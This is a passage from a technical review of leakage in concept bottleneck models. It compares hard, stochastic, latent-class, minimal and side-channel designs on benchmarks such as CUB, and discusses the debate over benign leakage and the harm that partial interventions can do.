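| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
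| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model comes within a point of the best soft model. Some of the other differences have little to do with the type of slot. The soft independent model gets every concept right in 48% of photographs and the hard model in 68%, but hardness can't explain this gap because both models train their encoders on the same concept loss. The hard model trained for 150 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 60 for the soft one, and had a more flexible head.

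A second dataset gives a cleaner comparison because all the models without a side channel trained for 20 epochs. The models predict an early warning score for hospital patients from 22 concepts such as "severe fever". The soft independent and hard models both got every concept right in 38.7% of cases. Modelling the dependence raised this to 41.0% and raised answer accuracy from 46.6% to 48.5%, slightly above the best soft model at 48.0%.

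On CUB, the autoregressive model's two figures are almost equal, which suggests that it recognises the species first and then outputs that species' attributes. Training on species-level labels rewards this. The head still receives only zeros and ones, but the value in the "black wings" slot need not depend on the bird's wings.

### Faster models of dependence

The autoregressive model is slow because it predicts the concepts one after another. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that it took 15 times as long at test time as a plain hard model. Their own encoder predicts a multivariate normal distribution over all the logits at once, with a mean for each concept and a covariance for each pair. The model draws a set of logits, turns each into a probability, and draws a 0 or 1 from it for the head. This last draw has no useful gradient,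 so training uses a smooth approximation for the gradient, which lets the encoder and the head train jointly.

Correcting concept a shifts the expected logit of concept b by

[covariance of a and b / variance of a] × (corrected logit of a − predicted logit of a).

Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8. Moving the logit for "black wings" from −1 to 1 raises the logit for "black breast" by 1.6. If that logit was −0.5, it becomes 1.1, and the probability of a black breast rises from 38% to 75%.

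This makes the choice of the corrected logit more important than in an ordinary model. If a user confirms a concept whose logit is already above the 95th percentile, replacing the logit with that percentile lowers it, along with the logits of all positively correlated concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore require the corrected logit to move in the direction of the label and to stay within a 99% confidence region of the predicted distribution. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* compared this rule with setting the concept to 0 or 1. Setting it to 0 or 1 usually gave the best or nearly the best answers, while the confidence region often gave better estimates of the concepts.

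*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* replaces the normal distribution with a set of typical combinations of concepts, called latent classes. The encoder predicts how likely each class is for the photograph, and within a class the concepts are independent:

p(c | x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) × Πⱼ p(cⱼ | class k, x).

Here πₖ(x) is the probability of class k. The paper's example is that earrings and necklaces tend to occur together because some people are dressed up, though neither causes the other. Suppose "dressed up" and "plain" are equally likely for a photograph. The probability of earrings is 0.9 if the person is dressed up and 0.1 if plain, and the probability of a necklace is 0.8 if dressed up and 0.2 if plain. The overall probability of a necklace is then 0.5. If a user confirms the earrings, Bayes' rule raises the probability of "dressed up" to 0.9, and the probability of a necklace rises to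 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. This update is exact, and it takes one multiplication per class followed by a weighted average for each remaining concept.

Most of the paper's comparison models use the same image networks, which are smaller than the one Havasi and colleagues used, so the CUB accuracies are lower. The last column gives CUB accuracy after five corrections, starting with the most uncertain concepts.

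| Model | CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB, five corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 67.5% | 69.6% | 39.3% | – |
| Hard | 67.3% | 68.8% | 38.0% | 76.8% |
| Stochastic, covariance per photograph | 69.9% | 70.9% | 38.2% | 87.5% |
| Latent class | 72.4% | 71.5% | 40.0% | 96.9% |

The latent class model took 1 to 3 milliseconds to correct ten concepts on 512 images, while the stochastic model took about a second because it has to solve an optimisation problem for each image. With 900 concepts, the stochastic model's concept layer had 104 million parameters, compared with 243,000 for a latent class model with ten classes.

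Part of the latent class model's advantage under corrections comes from an additional loss that trains its head on the true labels, which the comparison models lacked. On CIFAR-10, its average accuracy over all numbers of corrections was 1.5 points above the stochastic model's. The gap was 0.5 points when both models had the loss, and the stochastic model was slightly ahead when neither had it.

Stochastic and latent class models also lose some of the protection of independent training, because their encoders and heads adapt to each other. In principle, the encoder could shift hundreds of probabilities slightly, and the head could decode the pattern from the sampled zeros and ones. The test with shuffled concept labels roughly shows how much this matters. On CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, the latent class model stayed at chance and the stochastic model reached 5%, a small leak compared with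 the label-free model's 65%.

### Pulling the slot towards one value per label

Hard slots discard extra information after the encoder has produced it. Almudévar and colleagues instead try to keep the encoder from producing it. Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a third loss, which measures how badly the label predicts the slot's value. If the label predicts the value as well as the photograph does, the slot contains no information about the photograph beyond the label.

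The loss comes from an upper bound on I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the quantity that is zero for a minimal slot. The derivation uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q), which is the average of ln(p/q) over values drawn from p. The divergence is 0 if p and q are identical and positive otherwise.

1. The encoder computes a value fⱼ(x) for the photograph and adds random noise with a variance of 1. The slot therefore has a distribution p(zⱼ | x) even for a single photograph.
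2. The extra information is the average divergence between the slot's distribution for one photograph and its distribution over all photographs with the same label: I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = average of KL(p(zⱼ | x) ‖ p(zⱼ | cⱼ)).
3. The second distribution is hard to compute, so Almudévar and colleagues replace it with one of their own choice, q(zⱼ | cⱼ). The result is never too small, because average KL(p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ)) = I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) + average KL(p(zⱼ | cⱼ) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ)), and the last term cannot be negative.
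4. For q they choose a normal distribution with a variance of 1, centred on a fixed target t(cⱼ), which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The divergence between two normal distributions with a variance of 1 is half the squared distance between their centres, so the bound becomes the average of ½(fⱼ(x) − t(cⱼ))².

The extra information therefore shrinks towards zero as this average does. If the encoder outputs 2.8 for every bird with black wings and −2.8 for every other bird, the bound is 0.02 nats, or about 0.03 bits.

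The noise matters as much as the target. In an ordinary model, large weights in the head can magnify a tiny difference between two slot values. Here they would magnify the noise too, so a difference much smaller than the noise is almost unreadable. The encoder can't make the differences larger by scaling up all its values, because the targets stay at 3 and −3.

The full objective is to minimise

answer loss + β × Σⱼ concept lossⱼ + γ × Σⱼ (zⱼ − t(cⱼ))².

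The answer loss rewards any information that helps with the answer. The weight β sets how strongly training rewards a slot from which the concept can be read, and γ sets the penalty for everything else. With γ = 0 and no noise, this is an ordinary jointly trained model. (For a concept with several possible values, such as a colour, the slot is a vector, and its target has a 3 in the position of the correct value and zeros elsewhere.)

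### What minimality costs

Almudévar and colleagues tested the method with part of each concept list withheld. Each cell gives two percentages. The first is the uncertainty reduction ratio for the withheld, task-relevant factors, which measures what a helper learns from the slots beyond the labels. The second is answer accuracy.

| Dataset | Standard model | Minimal, low γ | Minimal, medium γ | Minimal, high γ |
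|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 18.1 / 100 | 2.5 / 100 | 0.2 / 32.2 | 0.0 / 30.1 |
| MPI3D | 28.1 / 99.9 | 10.7 / 92.7 | 6.7 / 46.0 | 0.0 / 24.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 17.6 / 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 / 77.6 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 2.8 / 77.4 | 2.4 / 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.4 / 91.1 | 1.0 / 90.6 | 0.9 / 90.1 | 0.7 / 88.7 |

On Shapes3D, the high penalty weight removes all the withheld information that the helper could find, and accuracy falls from 100% to 30.1%. The low accuracy mostly reflects how little information the named concepts contain about the answer. The task is to identify an object's shape, and Almudévar and colleagues selected the pictures so that the named concepts determine the shape only in combination with the floor and wall colours, which they withheld. Concept accuracy is 100% with or without the penalty, so the penalty hasn't made the model worse at recognising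 concepts. Autoregressive and stochastic models, which restrict the head in a different way, reach 29.7%. The labels therefore support an accuracy of about 30%, and the standard model's other 70 points came from information that its displayed concepts don't contain.

On CUB, the drop in species accuracy measures incompleteness less exactly. Species accuracy falls by 4.1 points at the high weight, but concept accuracy also falls slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8%. Because each photograph has dozens of concepts, that half-point drop means noticeably more photographs have at least one additional wrong concept, which may account for some of the lost species accuracy.

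A low ratio doesn't prove that a slot holds only its own concept. With the low weight on Shapes3D, the helper could remove only 2.5% of the uncertainty, yet answer accuracy was 100%, far above what the concepts support. The ratio covers only the withheld floor and wall colours, but the encoder can put the shape, which is the answer, into the slots.

On CIFAR-10, even the high weight hardly lowers the ratio. Almudévar and colleagues say that complete removal is difficult on datasets with high variance. A more specific reason may be that the penalty lets a slot keep the encoder's uncertainty about its concept. If a photograph leaves the concept uncertain, with probability p of being present, the value closest on average to the two targets is 6p − 3. The slot still encodes p, and the uncertainties of many slots together can reveal a good deal about the photograph. This uncertainty is absent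 on the two generated datasets, where the encoder recognises every concept perfectly, but concept accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only about 85%.

In the same tests, the models that pass hard values to the head score surprisingly badly. On Shapes3D, the ratio is 18.4% for the autoregressive model and 21.8% for the stochastic one, no better than the standard model's 18.1%. Almudévar and colleagues measured the graded values, which contain the withheld information, before the model turns them into zeros and ones. The head never receives that information, as the 29.7% accuracy confirms.

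Only the values that reach the head matter for explaining the model's answer, and hard-slot models do well on those. But Almudévar and colleagues are right that the graded values are not clean, which becomes a problem if a developer displays them or trains another head on them.

A minimal model also needs a suitable γ, and the useful range varies between datasets. The high setting was 5 on Shapes3D but 0.3 on CUB. Besides the oracle impurity score, Almudévar and colleagues tried centred kernel alignment as a substitute for the ratio when choosing γ. This measures how closely similarities between photographs' slots match similarities between their labels. Across models, its absolute rank correlation with the ratio was between 0.71 and 0.95, depending on the dataset. In the intervention tests, low and medium values of γ worked best when users corrected only some concepts, while higher values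 brought larger gains once users had corrected many.

### Reducing the pressure to leak

Moreau and colleagues keep soft slots and joint training, but penalise leakage directly and make the head more flexible. Their model, f-CBM, uses CLIP to process images and text. Its concept labels are graded scores instead of yes-or-no values.

The penalty is based on the concepts-task score, which compares how much a slot and its label reveal about the answer. Counting values in intervals can't provide a training signal, because moving a value slightly within its interval changes nothing. Moreau and colleagues use a kernel density estimate instead. They place a small bell curve on every slot value in the data and average the curves, once over all examples and once for each class. The slot's information about the answer is then estimated as

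average of ln [density of the value within its own class / density of the value overall].

A value that is twice as common in its own class as overall adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the average. Every small change in a slot now changes the estimate smoothly, so training can reduce it. The leakage loss is

[(slot's information about the answer − label's information about the answer) / H(Y)]².

Squaring also penalises a slot for carrying less information about the answer than its label does. The total loss adds this penalty to the answer loss and the concept loss. The penalty's weight rises gradually during training so that it doesn't disrupt early concept learning.

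The head is a single Kolmogorov–Arnold layer. A linear head multiplies each slot by one weight per class. This layer instead learns a curve for each slot and class, and adds up the heights of the curves:

score of class y = s_y × Σᵢ φᵢ,y(slot i),

where s_y is a learned scale and φᵢ,y is the curve. A user can plot every curve and see, for example, that "athletic performance" raises the score for sports news up to a certain level and then has no further effect. With a linear head, the encoder would have to build that levelling-off into the slot.

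The curves help only with graded concepts. If a slot can hold only 0 or 1, the curve matters at only two points, and a single weight plus a constant can fit any two points. The layer also can't represent interactions between concepts. Like a linear head, a sum of separate curves can't compute the XOR of two binary concepts, so training on such a rule still encourages leakage.

The next table compares f-CBM with independent training on news articles in four categories and on 15 bird species from CUB. Concept error is the root-mean-square difference from the concept scores.

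| Data and size of CLIP | Training | Answer accuracy | Concept error | Task leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, base | Independent | 97.3% | 0.045 | 0.027 |
| News, base | f-CBM | 97.7% | 0.079 | 0.005 |
| Birds, base | Independent | 66.2% | 0.121 | 0.032 |
| Birds, base | f-CBM | 79.3% | 0.200 | 0.026 |
| Birds, large | Independent | 72.3% | 0.081 | 0.025 |
| Birds, large | f-CBM | 85.3% | 0.273 | 0.045 |

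On news, f-CBM leaks much less than independent training, and far less than a jointly trained label-free model, which has a task leakage of 0.388. Moreau and colleagues state that f-CBM beats every competitor on leakage by a large margin for all datasets and model sizes, but in their results for birds with the larger CLIP, independent training leaks less. It also has a much smaller concept error there, but much lower accuracy. Its head is linear, so some of the accuracy difference may come from the head.

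They also tested the two components separately on news. The flexible head roughly halved the concept error, from 0.220 to 0.107, and cut task leakage from 0.208 to 0.145, while accuracy hardly changed. The penalty cut task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points.

f-CBM's training minimises almost the same quantity that the test measures, so a low score is weaker evidence for f-CBM than for a model trained without the penalty. The penalty also misses what the score misses, such as information split across several slots. Interventions are a more independent check. On news data, f-CBM was the only model whose accuracy rose consistently as more concepts were corrected. The independently trained model improved at first and then declined slightly, while CT-CBM, whose training lets leftover information bypass the slots, became less accurate.

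### Confining leakage to marked branches

In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) allow some leakage but show the user where it occurs. Their head is a decision tree, which tests one condition at a time until it reaches a leaf with an answer. They build it in three steps.

1. They train the encoder on the concept labels, and separately train a tree on the true labels. This tree uses only yes-or-no concepts, so its questions don't depend on anything else in the slots.
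2. They take the training examples in each leaf and try to split them further, now using the encoder's probabilities for the concepts that led to that leaf. The other concepts remain yes or no. The new branches must keep the same minimum number of examples per leaf as the first tree, so a further split can't result merely from a looser limit.
3. If the tree is small enough to read, they attach the new branches to the original tree and mark them.

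Suppose a leaf contains 50 crows and 50 ravens, all with black wings and black bills. The labels can't separate them, so the first tree stops there. A new branch might split them by whether the probability of "black wings" is above 0.93. If this gives one group of 45 crows and 5 ravens and another of 5 crows and 45 ravens, the uncertainty about the species falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. Ragkousis and Parbhoo use this 0.53-bit drop as the leakage at that split.

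A user who follows a bird down the tree can therefore see where the named concepts are no longer enough to classify it. Leaves that get no new branch remain free of leakage in this sense. The meaning of the new question is less clear. Ragkousis and Parbhoo adjust the probabilities to match how often the encoder is right, so a user can read 0.93 as a level of confidence, but this doesn't explain why the encoder's confidence is higher for crows. If the slots come from a jointly trained model, the probabilities can't be read even as confidence, because training on the answer may have shifted them. A search over many possible thresholds can also find splits that separate the training examples by chance, and the minimum leaf size limits this risk without removing it.

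### How the methods compare

All of these methods limit the extra information in a slot, but none controls which part of the photograph the slot depends on. The table assumes that the concept labels are accurate.

| Method | What it secures | Main cost | Concept labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training, soft slots | The head has not learned to use extra information, though the slots may hold it | Lower accuracy than joint training | Labels for all concepts, to train both parts |
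| Independent training, hard slots | As above, and each slot passes on at most 1 bit | Loses legitimate uncertainty as well as leakage | As above |
| Autoregressive | Same as hard slots with independent training | About 15 times as slow at test time | As above |
| Stochastic | At most 1 bit per drawn slot, but the head can adapt to the encoder | Memory grows with the square of the number of concepts, and corrections are slow | Can skip missing labels (CUB accuracy 69.1% with half missing) |
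| Latent class | Same as stochastic | Training steps take two to three times as long as for a hard model | Can skip missing labels (CUB accuracy 70.8% with half missing) |
| Minimal | A penalty on an upper bound for all extra information in a slot | Accuracy that the concepts don't support, and tuning of γ | Labels for every slot that has a target |
| f-CBM | Usually lower task leakage, with no guarantee | A larger concept error than independent training in most tests, and curves in place of weights | Graded scores, which other models can supply |
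| Tree-based | Leakage only in marked branches | Large trees are hard to read | Labels for all concepts, to build the first tree |

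## Should extra information be allowed when the named concepts are incomplete?

Extra information is worth allowing if accuracy matters most and users know that the displayed concepts are only part of the reason for the answer. It isn't acceptable in a model that presents its concepts as the whole reason.

When the concept labels can't determine the answer, a developer can accept lower accuracy, let the model use unnamed information, or add concepts to the list.

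### What an incomplete list costs

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compares models on two shortened concept lists. Incomplete CUB keeps 22 of the 112 bird concepts, and incomplete AwA2 keeps 9 of the 85 animal concepts.

| Model | Incomplete CUB | Incomplete AwA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard slots | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Concept embedding | 64.8% | 91.9% |
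| Hard slots plus 20 unnamed units | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Linear head on the true labels | 84.9% | 76.2% |

The last row is close to the best accuracy any head could reach with perfect concept predictions. In both datasets, all photographs of a class have the same list of concept labels, each zero or one. A linear head can separate any two different lists of this kind, so it must make mistakes only where two classes have the same list. The 84.9% on CUB therefore suggests that the 22 concepts give the 200 species about 170 different lists.

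The two datasets lose accuracy for different reasons. On AwA2, no model can get much above 76% from the named concepts, so at least 15 points of the 91.8% must come from unnamed information. On CUB, the concept labels would support higher accuracy than any of the models reaches. The hard model falls 37 points short of what the labels would support because it mispredicts concepts, not because concepts are missing. With all 112 concepts it reaches 69.6%, probably because the extra concepts repeat some of the information and help the head compensate for errors. Incomplete CUB, the main test case in this debate, is therefore only partly a test of incompleteness.

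### How side channels work

A hybrid model places unnamed units next to the named slots, and the head uses both. A residual model keeps a head that uses only the concepts, but adds the class scores of a second predictor that uses the network's activations directly. In a concept embedding model, the slots themselves contain the extra information.

In most hybrid models, a correction changes a named concept but not the unnamed units. Marcou and colleagues instead extend the stochastic model to cover the unnamed units, so a correction shifts them by the same covariance rule that shifts correlated concepts. If the model predicts that a unit rises with "webbed feet" in a given photograph, confirming webbed feet raises the unit too. If the two rise and fall together only across photographs, the correction leaves the unit almost unchanged.

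### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete lists are the normal case and that a model without leakage is then too inaccurate to be practical. He proposes to control leakage instead of removing it. In his account, each slot has a part C̄ᵢ that a correction replaces and a remainder Rᵢ that it leaves alone. (In a hybrid model, all the slots share one remainder, the unnamed units.) Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

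- **Sufficiency of the remainder:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). For someone who knows the concept labels, the remainders together add as much about the answer as the whole photograph does.
- **Localization:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The replaceable part of slot i adds as much to its remainder and the other slots, Ĉ₋ᵢ, as label i adds to the other labels, C₋ᵢ.

In the earlier toy task, the answer is a pair of coin flips (c, n) and only c has a name. A model with c in its slot and n in an unnamed unit meets both conditions, and all four quantities are 1 bit. If the unit holds both c and n, the first condition is still met but localization fails, because the slot adds 0 bits while the label adds 1. The head could then read everything from the unit, in which case correcting the slot would not change the answer.

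To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss to the usual training. It is the answer loss after replacing every concept with its correct value:

intervention loss = average of −log q(correct answer | all concepts corrected).

If the head is flexible enough to make the best use of what it receives, this loss equals

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The first term depends only on the data, so reducing the loss means increasing I(Y; R | C), which can't exceed I(Y; X | C). When the loss is at its minimum, the remainder is as informative as the encoder can make it, and the first condition holds if the encoder is flexible enough.

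The loss doesn't enforce localization in the same way. In the example, a unit that holds both c and n also achieves a loss of zero. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that simplicity bias leads to localization anyway. Neural networks tend to learn simpler solutions when several fit the data, and encoding only n is simpler than encoding n and a second copy of c. Training may also favor localization more directly, because whenever the encoder mispredicts c, a head that relies on the corrected slot does better than one that relies on the unit's copy. That advantage disappears if the encoder makes no mistakes on its training photographs.

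Adding an intervention loss generalises existing methods. As the weight on this loss grows, training an ordinary concept bottleneck model approaches independent training. RandInt approximates the loss by correcting randomly chosen concepts. Adding the loss to a concept embedding model increased training time by only about 10%.

### The experiment with 22 concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga trained a hybrid model with 500 unnamed units on a version of CUB with an incomplete concept set, and compared it with an independently trained model that had only the 22 named concepts. The hybrid model identified the correct species for 73.31% of images, and the independent model for 47.61%. Their average concept AUCs were almost the same, at 93.65% and 93.90%.

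He also compared the heads, which are linear in both models, by listing the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and independent models shared 4.31 of the five, while two independent models with different random starts shared 4.45. A hybrid model trained without the intervention loss shared only 2.01 with the independent model. The pattern was similar for lists of other lengths.

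Large hybrid models trained without the intervention loss hardly responded to corrections. Marcou and colleagues found the same in their own design, where correcting the concepts left accuracy almost unchanged in a model with 500 unnamed units and no intervention loss. When they added the loss, models with 20 and 500 units responded strongly and in similar ways.

Espinosa Zarlenga also trained an otherwise ordinary network with no concept loss. During training, he computed the intervention loss by overwriting 22 of its internal units with the true concept labels. The network learned to respond to corrections, and those units predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 80.79%. This supports his hypothesis, since no loss term directly trained the units to match the labels. The labels still influenced training, though, because the head learned from them what a 1 or a 0 in each unit meant.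 A model can therefore respond well to corrections even if its units are considerably worse at predicting their concepts than those of a model trained with a concept loss.

He obtained similar intervention results on four more tasks. One was a scene-recognition task with 717 classes and only about 20 pictures per class. This made memorisation likely, so he also tested versions that randomly switched off 75% of the unnamed units during training.

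### Where the 26 points come from

The experiment doesn't show how much of the 26-point gain passes through the unnamed units. The hybrid model has 500 more units than the independent one, but its encoder and head also train together, which lets the named slots leak too.

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) helps separate the effects of joint training and the side channel. It tested jointly trained models on the same 22-concept task, and the 2026 experiment reused its settings. A joint model with no side channel reached 56.5%, so joint training accounts for about 9 of the 26 points. The other 17, or roughly two thirds, appear only when the model has unnamed units. This division is rough because there is less to gain from leakage through the slots when a side channel is available.

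The units' share could be even larger. In the same paper, an ordinary network without any concepts reached 71.4%, so the 500 units could in principle produce nearly the whole answer by themselves. The gain also need not come from attributes missing from the list. The labels alone support about 85% accuracy, so the units may partly be giving the head correct information about concepts that the slots get wrong. That would improve accuracy, but the user would see the slots' wrong values instead of the information behind the answer.

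### Why similar weights are not enough

The overlap in weights is good evidence that both heads rely most on the same named concepts. Part of this overlap follows from the training method, because the intervention loss trains the hybrid head on true labels, as independent training does.

A list of the largest weights also leaves out the combined effect of many small ones. Suppose five named slots each have a weight of 2, 500 unnamed units each have a weight of 0.1, and all of them have a value of 1. The named slots add 10 to the score and the unnamed units add 50, but the five largest weights all belong to named concepts. Unnamed units also have no fixed upper limit on their values, so even a unit with a small weight can add a lot to the score.

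The displayed reason is weakest for species that share all 22 labels. After every named concept is corrected, only the unnamed units can distinguish two such species, so the weights on the named concepts can't explain why the model chose one over the other, even if they exactly match an independent model's weights.

### Correct labels can still do harm

Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that the two conditions don't guarantee that a model will respond well to corrections, which also depends on the head. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored, proves that corrections can do unlimited harm even when localization holds exactly and the first condition holds almost exactly.

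A small example shows how. Let the answer be a number that depends on the named concept c and the unnamed factor n:

| c | n | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 101 |

Suppose that in 10% of photographs the encoder misreads c and n together. It confuses 0 with 1, or 100 with 101, so the answer is off by only 1. If a user corrects c, the unnamed unit still holds the wrong n, and the answer is off by 100. Localization holds exactly, and the remainder falls 0.47 bits short of the first condition. This shortfall shrinks towards zero as misreadings become rarer, but a developer could still make the harm as large as desired by spacing the answers further apart.

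Verghese and colleagues looked for such harm on CUB, using 80 lists of 50 concepts and 512 random orders of correction. They called a set of corrections harmful if it raised the average answer loss above its level with no corrections. With the intervention loss, fully corrected models did slightly better than uncorrected ones, but 91.2% of the orders still included a point where the corrections made so far were harmful. Harm from partial correction matters because few users will correct all 50 concepts.

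They therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse:

monotonic loss = average of max(0, answer loss after one more correction − answer loss before it).

Training estimates this average from randomly chosen corrections. The penalty adjusts the head and the unnamed units but not the predicted concepts, so the model can't reduce the penalty by distorting them. With both losses, the share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and the average largest harm along an order fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004.

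The harm was thus frequent but small, at least on average over all photographs. Species accuracy was about 78% with or without the two losses. Concept predictions were somewhat less accurate with the losses, with a mean squared error of 0.141 without either loss, 0.156 with the intervention loss and 0.146 with both. Harm was greater for less complete concept lists, which are the main reason for allowing leakage.

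### What happens when the photographs change

Unnamed information can become misleading when new photographs differ from the training ones. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. They added speckled noise to test photographs and then corrected the concepts. Once every concept was corrected, an ordinary model with one number per concept was as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones. Concept embedding models were still much less accurate on noisy photographs than on clean ones, because their corrected vectors still contained distorted information.

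Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each concept vector into a fixed part g, which is the same for every photograph, and a part r(x) computed from the photograph:

v⁺ = g⁺ + (1 − H(p)) × r⁺(x).

The vector v⁻ has the same form. H(p) is the entropy, in bits, of the predicted concept probability. The photograph's part vanishes at p = 0.5, but about 53% of it remains at p = 0.9 and about 92% at p = 0.99. Another loss trains the head to answer from the fixed parts alone when the concept labels are correct.

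On incomplete CUB, MixCEM matched the concept embedding model's accuracy on clean photographs (74.5% against 74.4%). With noise in 5% of the pixels and no corrections, MixCEM's accuracy was 29.7%, against 24.1% for the concept embedding model. The advantage was larger after corrections, up to about 48% on noisy photographs from incomplete AwA2. When each species' usual background changed at test time, MixCEM also performed better than most other models with side channels.

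The gate lets less unnamed information through when the encoder is uncertain, so if a shifted photograph makes the encoder confidently wrong, most of that information still gets through. MixCEM also didn't always recover its full accuracy on shifted photographs, even after corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) later defended leakage in *Position*, the slides for his conference talk. He doubts that leakage spoils corrections and interpretability, but doesn't dispute that it can be unsafe. His paper treats shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks. This is true, but a side channel lets shortcuts affect the answer even after users correct the concepts.

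### Measuring reliance on a side channel

In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measure how often the side channel changes the answer. They keep each test photograph's concept predictions but replace its unnamed values with those of the training photographs, so that the side channel carries no information about that photograph. They then average the resulting predictions of the answer. Their sidechannel independence score is the share of photographs for which the answer stays the same. With 1,000 test photographs, the sampling error is at most about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

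In the coin-flip example, the model with c in its slot and n in its unit scores about 50% without the unit, because it has to guess n. So a model can satisfy both conditions of benign leakage and still depend on unnamed information for half of its answers.

Debot and Marra found low scores in existing models trained only for accuracy. In one task, adding two handwritten digits, models with flexible heads relied on the side channel even though the digit labels determine the sum. Penalizing the difference between predictions with and without the side channel removed this reliance and kept accuracy high. Linear heads can't compute the sum from the digit labels, so those models were accurate only when they relied on the side channel.

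The penalty can have little effect on accuracy even when the concepts are incomplete. On CelebA, a model with a linear head reached 84.94% accuracy without the penalty and 84.75% with it. The largest weights for "young" belonged to concepts such as grey hair when the penalty was used, whereas many of them belonged to unnamed units when it was not.

Debot and Marra also note that a good response to corrections can't replace this measurement, because a model can use its concepts and still rely heavily on the side channel. But their score doesn't count leakage through the named slots, so a model without a side channel scores 100% by definition, however much its slots leak.

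### Is a partial explanation good enough?

Debot and Marra hold that a prediction has interpretable representations only if it comes entirely from units that people can interpret. A model with an active side channel only partly meets this standard, and on that view its concepts shouldn't be presented as the reason for its answer.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that such objections can't be tested unless critics define interpretability, and that his hybrid model does as well as the independent one on the usual measures. He adds that a partial explanation is still useful, since experts also explain their judgements partially. He sees no reason to prefer a model without leakage, because he thinks its explanations are no more complete and its answers are much less accurate.

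The first reply is somewhat weaker now that the sidechannel independence score provides a measurable criterion that a leaky model can fail. The second doesn't distinguish explaining why a bird belongs to its species from explaining why a model gave its answer. With an incomplete list, no model can fully explain the species. But a model with clean slots and no side channel can fully explain its answer, because the answer depends only on the displayed concepts. If it confuses two species with identical labels, the user can see that those concepts don't separate them. A leaky model may classify both species correctly, but it shows the same reasons for both.

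A user who mainly wants correct answers may reasonably prefer the leaky model, but higher accuracy doesn't make up for the leakage when a user has to check or challenge a decision. One compromise would be to show the answer from the concepts alone next to the model's actual answer. If the two agree, the concepts are enough to support the answer. If they differ, the display can include a note that the model relied on information outside the named concepts.

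### Adding concepts until little is left over

The third choice is to find the missing concepts. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, present CT-CBM, which uses a side channel as a temporary gauge of what is missing from a text classifier:

1. A small language model assigns topics to every text, and a clustering method groups similar topics into candidate concepts.
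2. CT-CBM ranks the candidates by how strongly they influence the original classifier.
3. It adds the concepts in that order and trains a model with a residual connection alongside the slots.
4. It stops when the residual connection's importance no longer falls, picks the version in which that importance was lowest, and removes the connection.

For each class, the importance is

|residual contribution| / (|residual contribution| + sum of |each concept's contribution|).

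This ratio can understate the importance of the residual connection because positive and negative effects cancel within the residual contribution but not among the concepts. For example, if the residual and the concepts each contribute +5 and −4, each changes the score by 1. But the formula counts 1 for the residual and 9 for the concepts, so it gives the residual an importance of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

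| Texts | Original classifier | CT-CBM | Concepts | Concept F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 91.0% | 90.6% | 11 | 0.63 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 99.4% | 99.3% | 10 | 0.61 |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7% | 57.5% | 13 | 0.53 |
| Film plots | 91.7% | 90.6% | 11 | 0.53 |

These results are for the smaller of two language models. A dozen concepts nearly match the original classifier on three datasets, but the five-point gap on medical abstracts shows that the gauge can level off before the list is complete. The F1 scores show that the slots often disagree with their labels, which themselves come from a language model. In one example, the word "internet" strongly activates the concept "Financial terms related to money", which supports the answer "science and technology", so the slot is useful but misleadingly named.

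Removing the residual connection guarantees that no side channel remains, but the concepts may not supply the information it carried. In the language model from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), removing the unexplained residual raised the measured contribution of concepts to 100% by construction but sharply reduced the model's abilities.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, published in October, instead compare the growing concept model with an opaque "teacher" trained on the same features. Their candidates come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any one input. In each round, AnyBottle finds the inputs on which its current concepts reproduce the teacher's output least well. It then looks for parts of those inputs that the teacher uses and the concept model doesn't,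 and makes a shortlist of features that are active there. From the shortlist it adds the feature with the highest score,

‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖,

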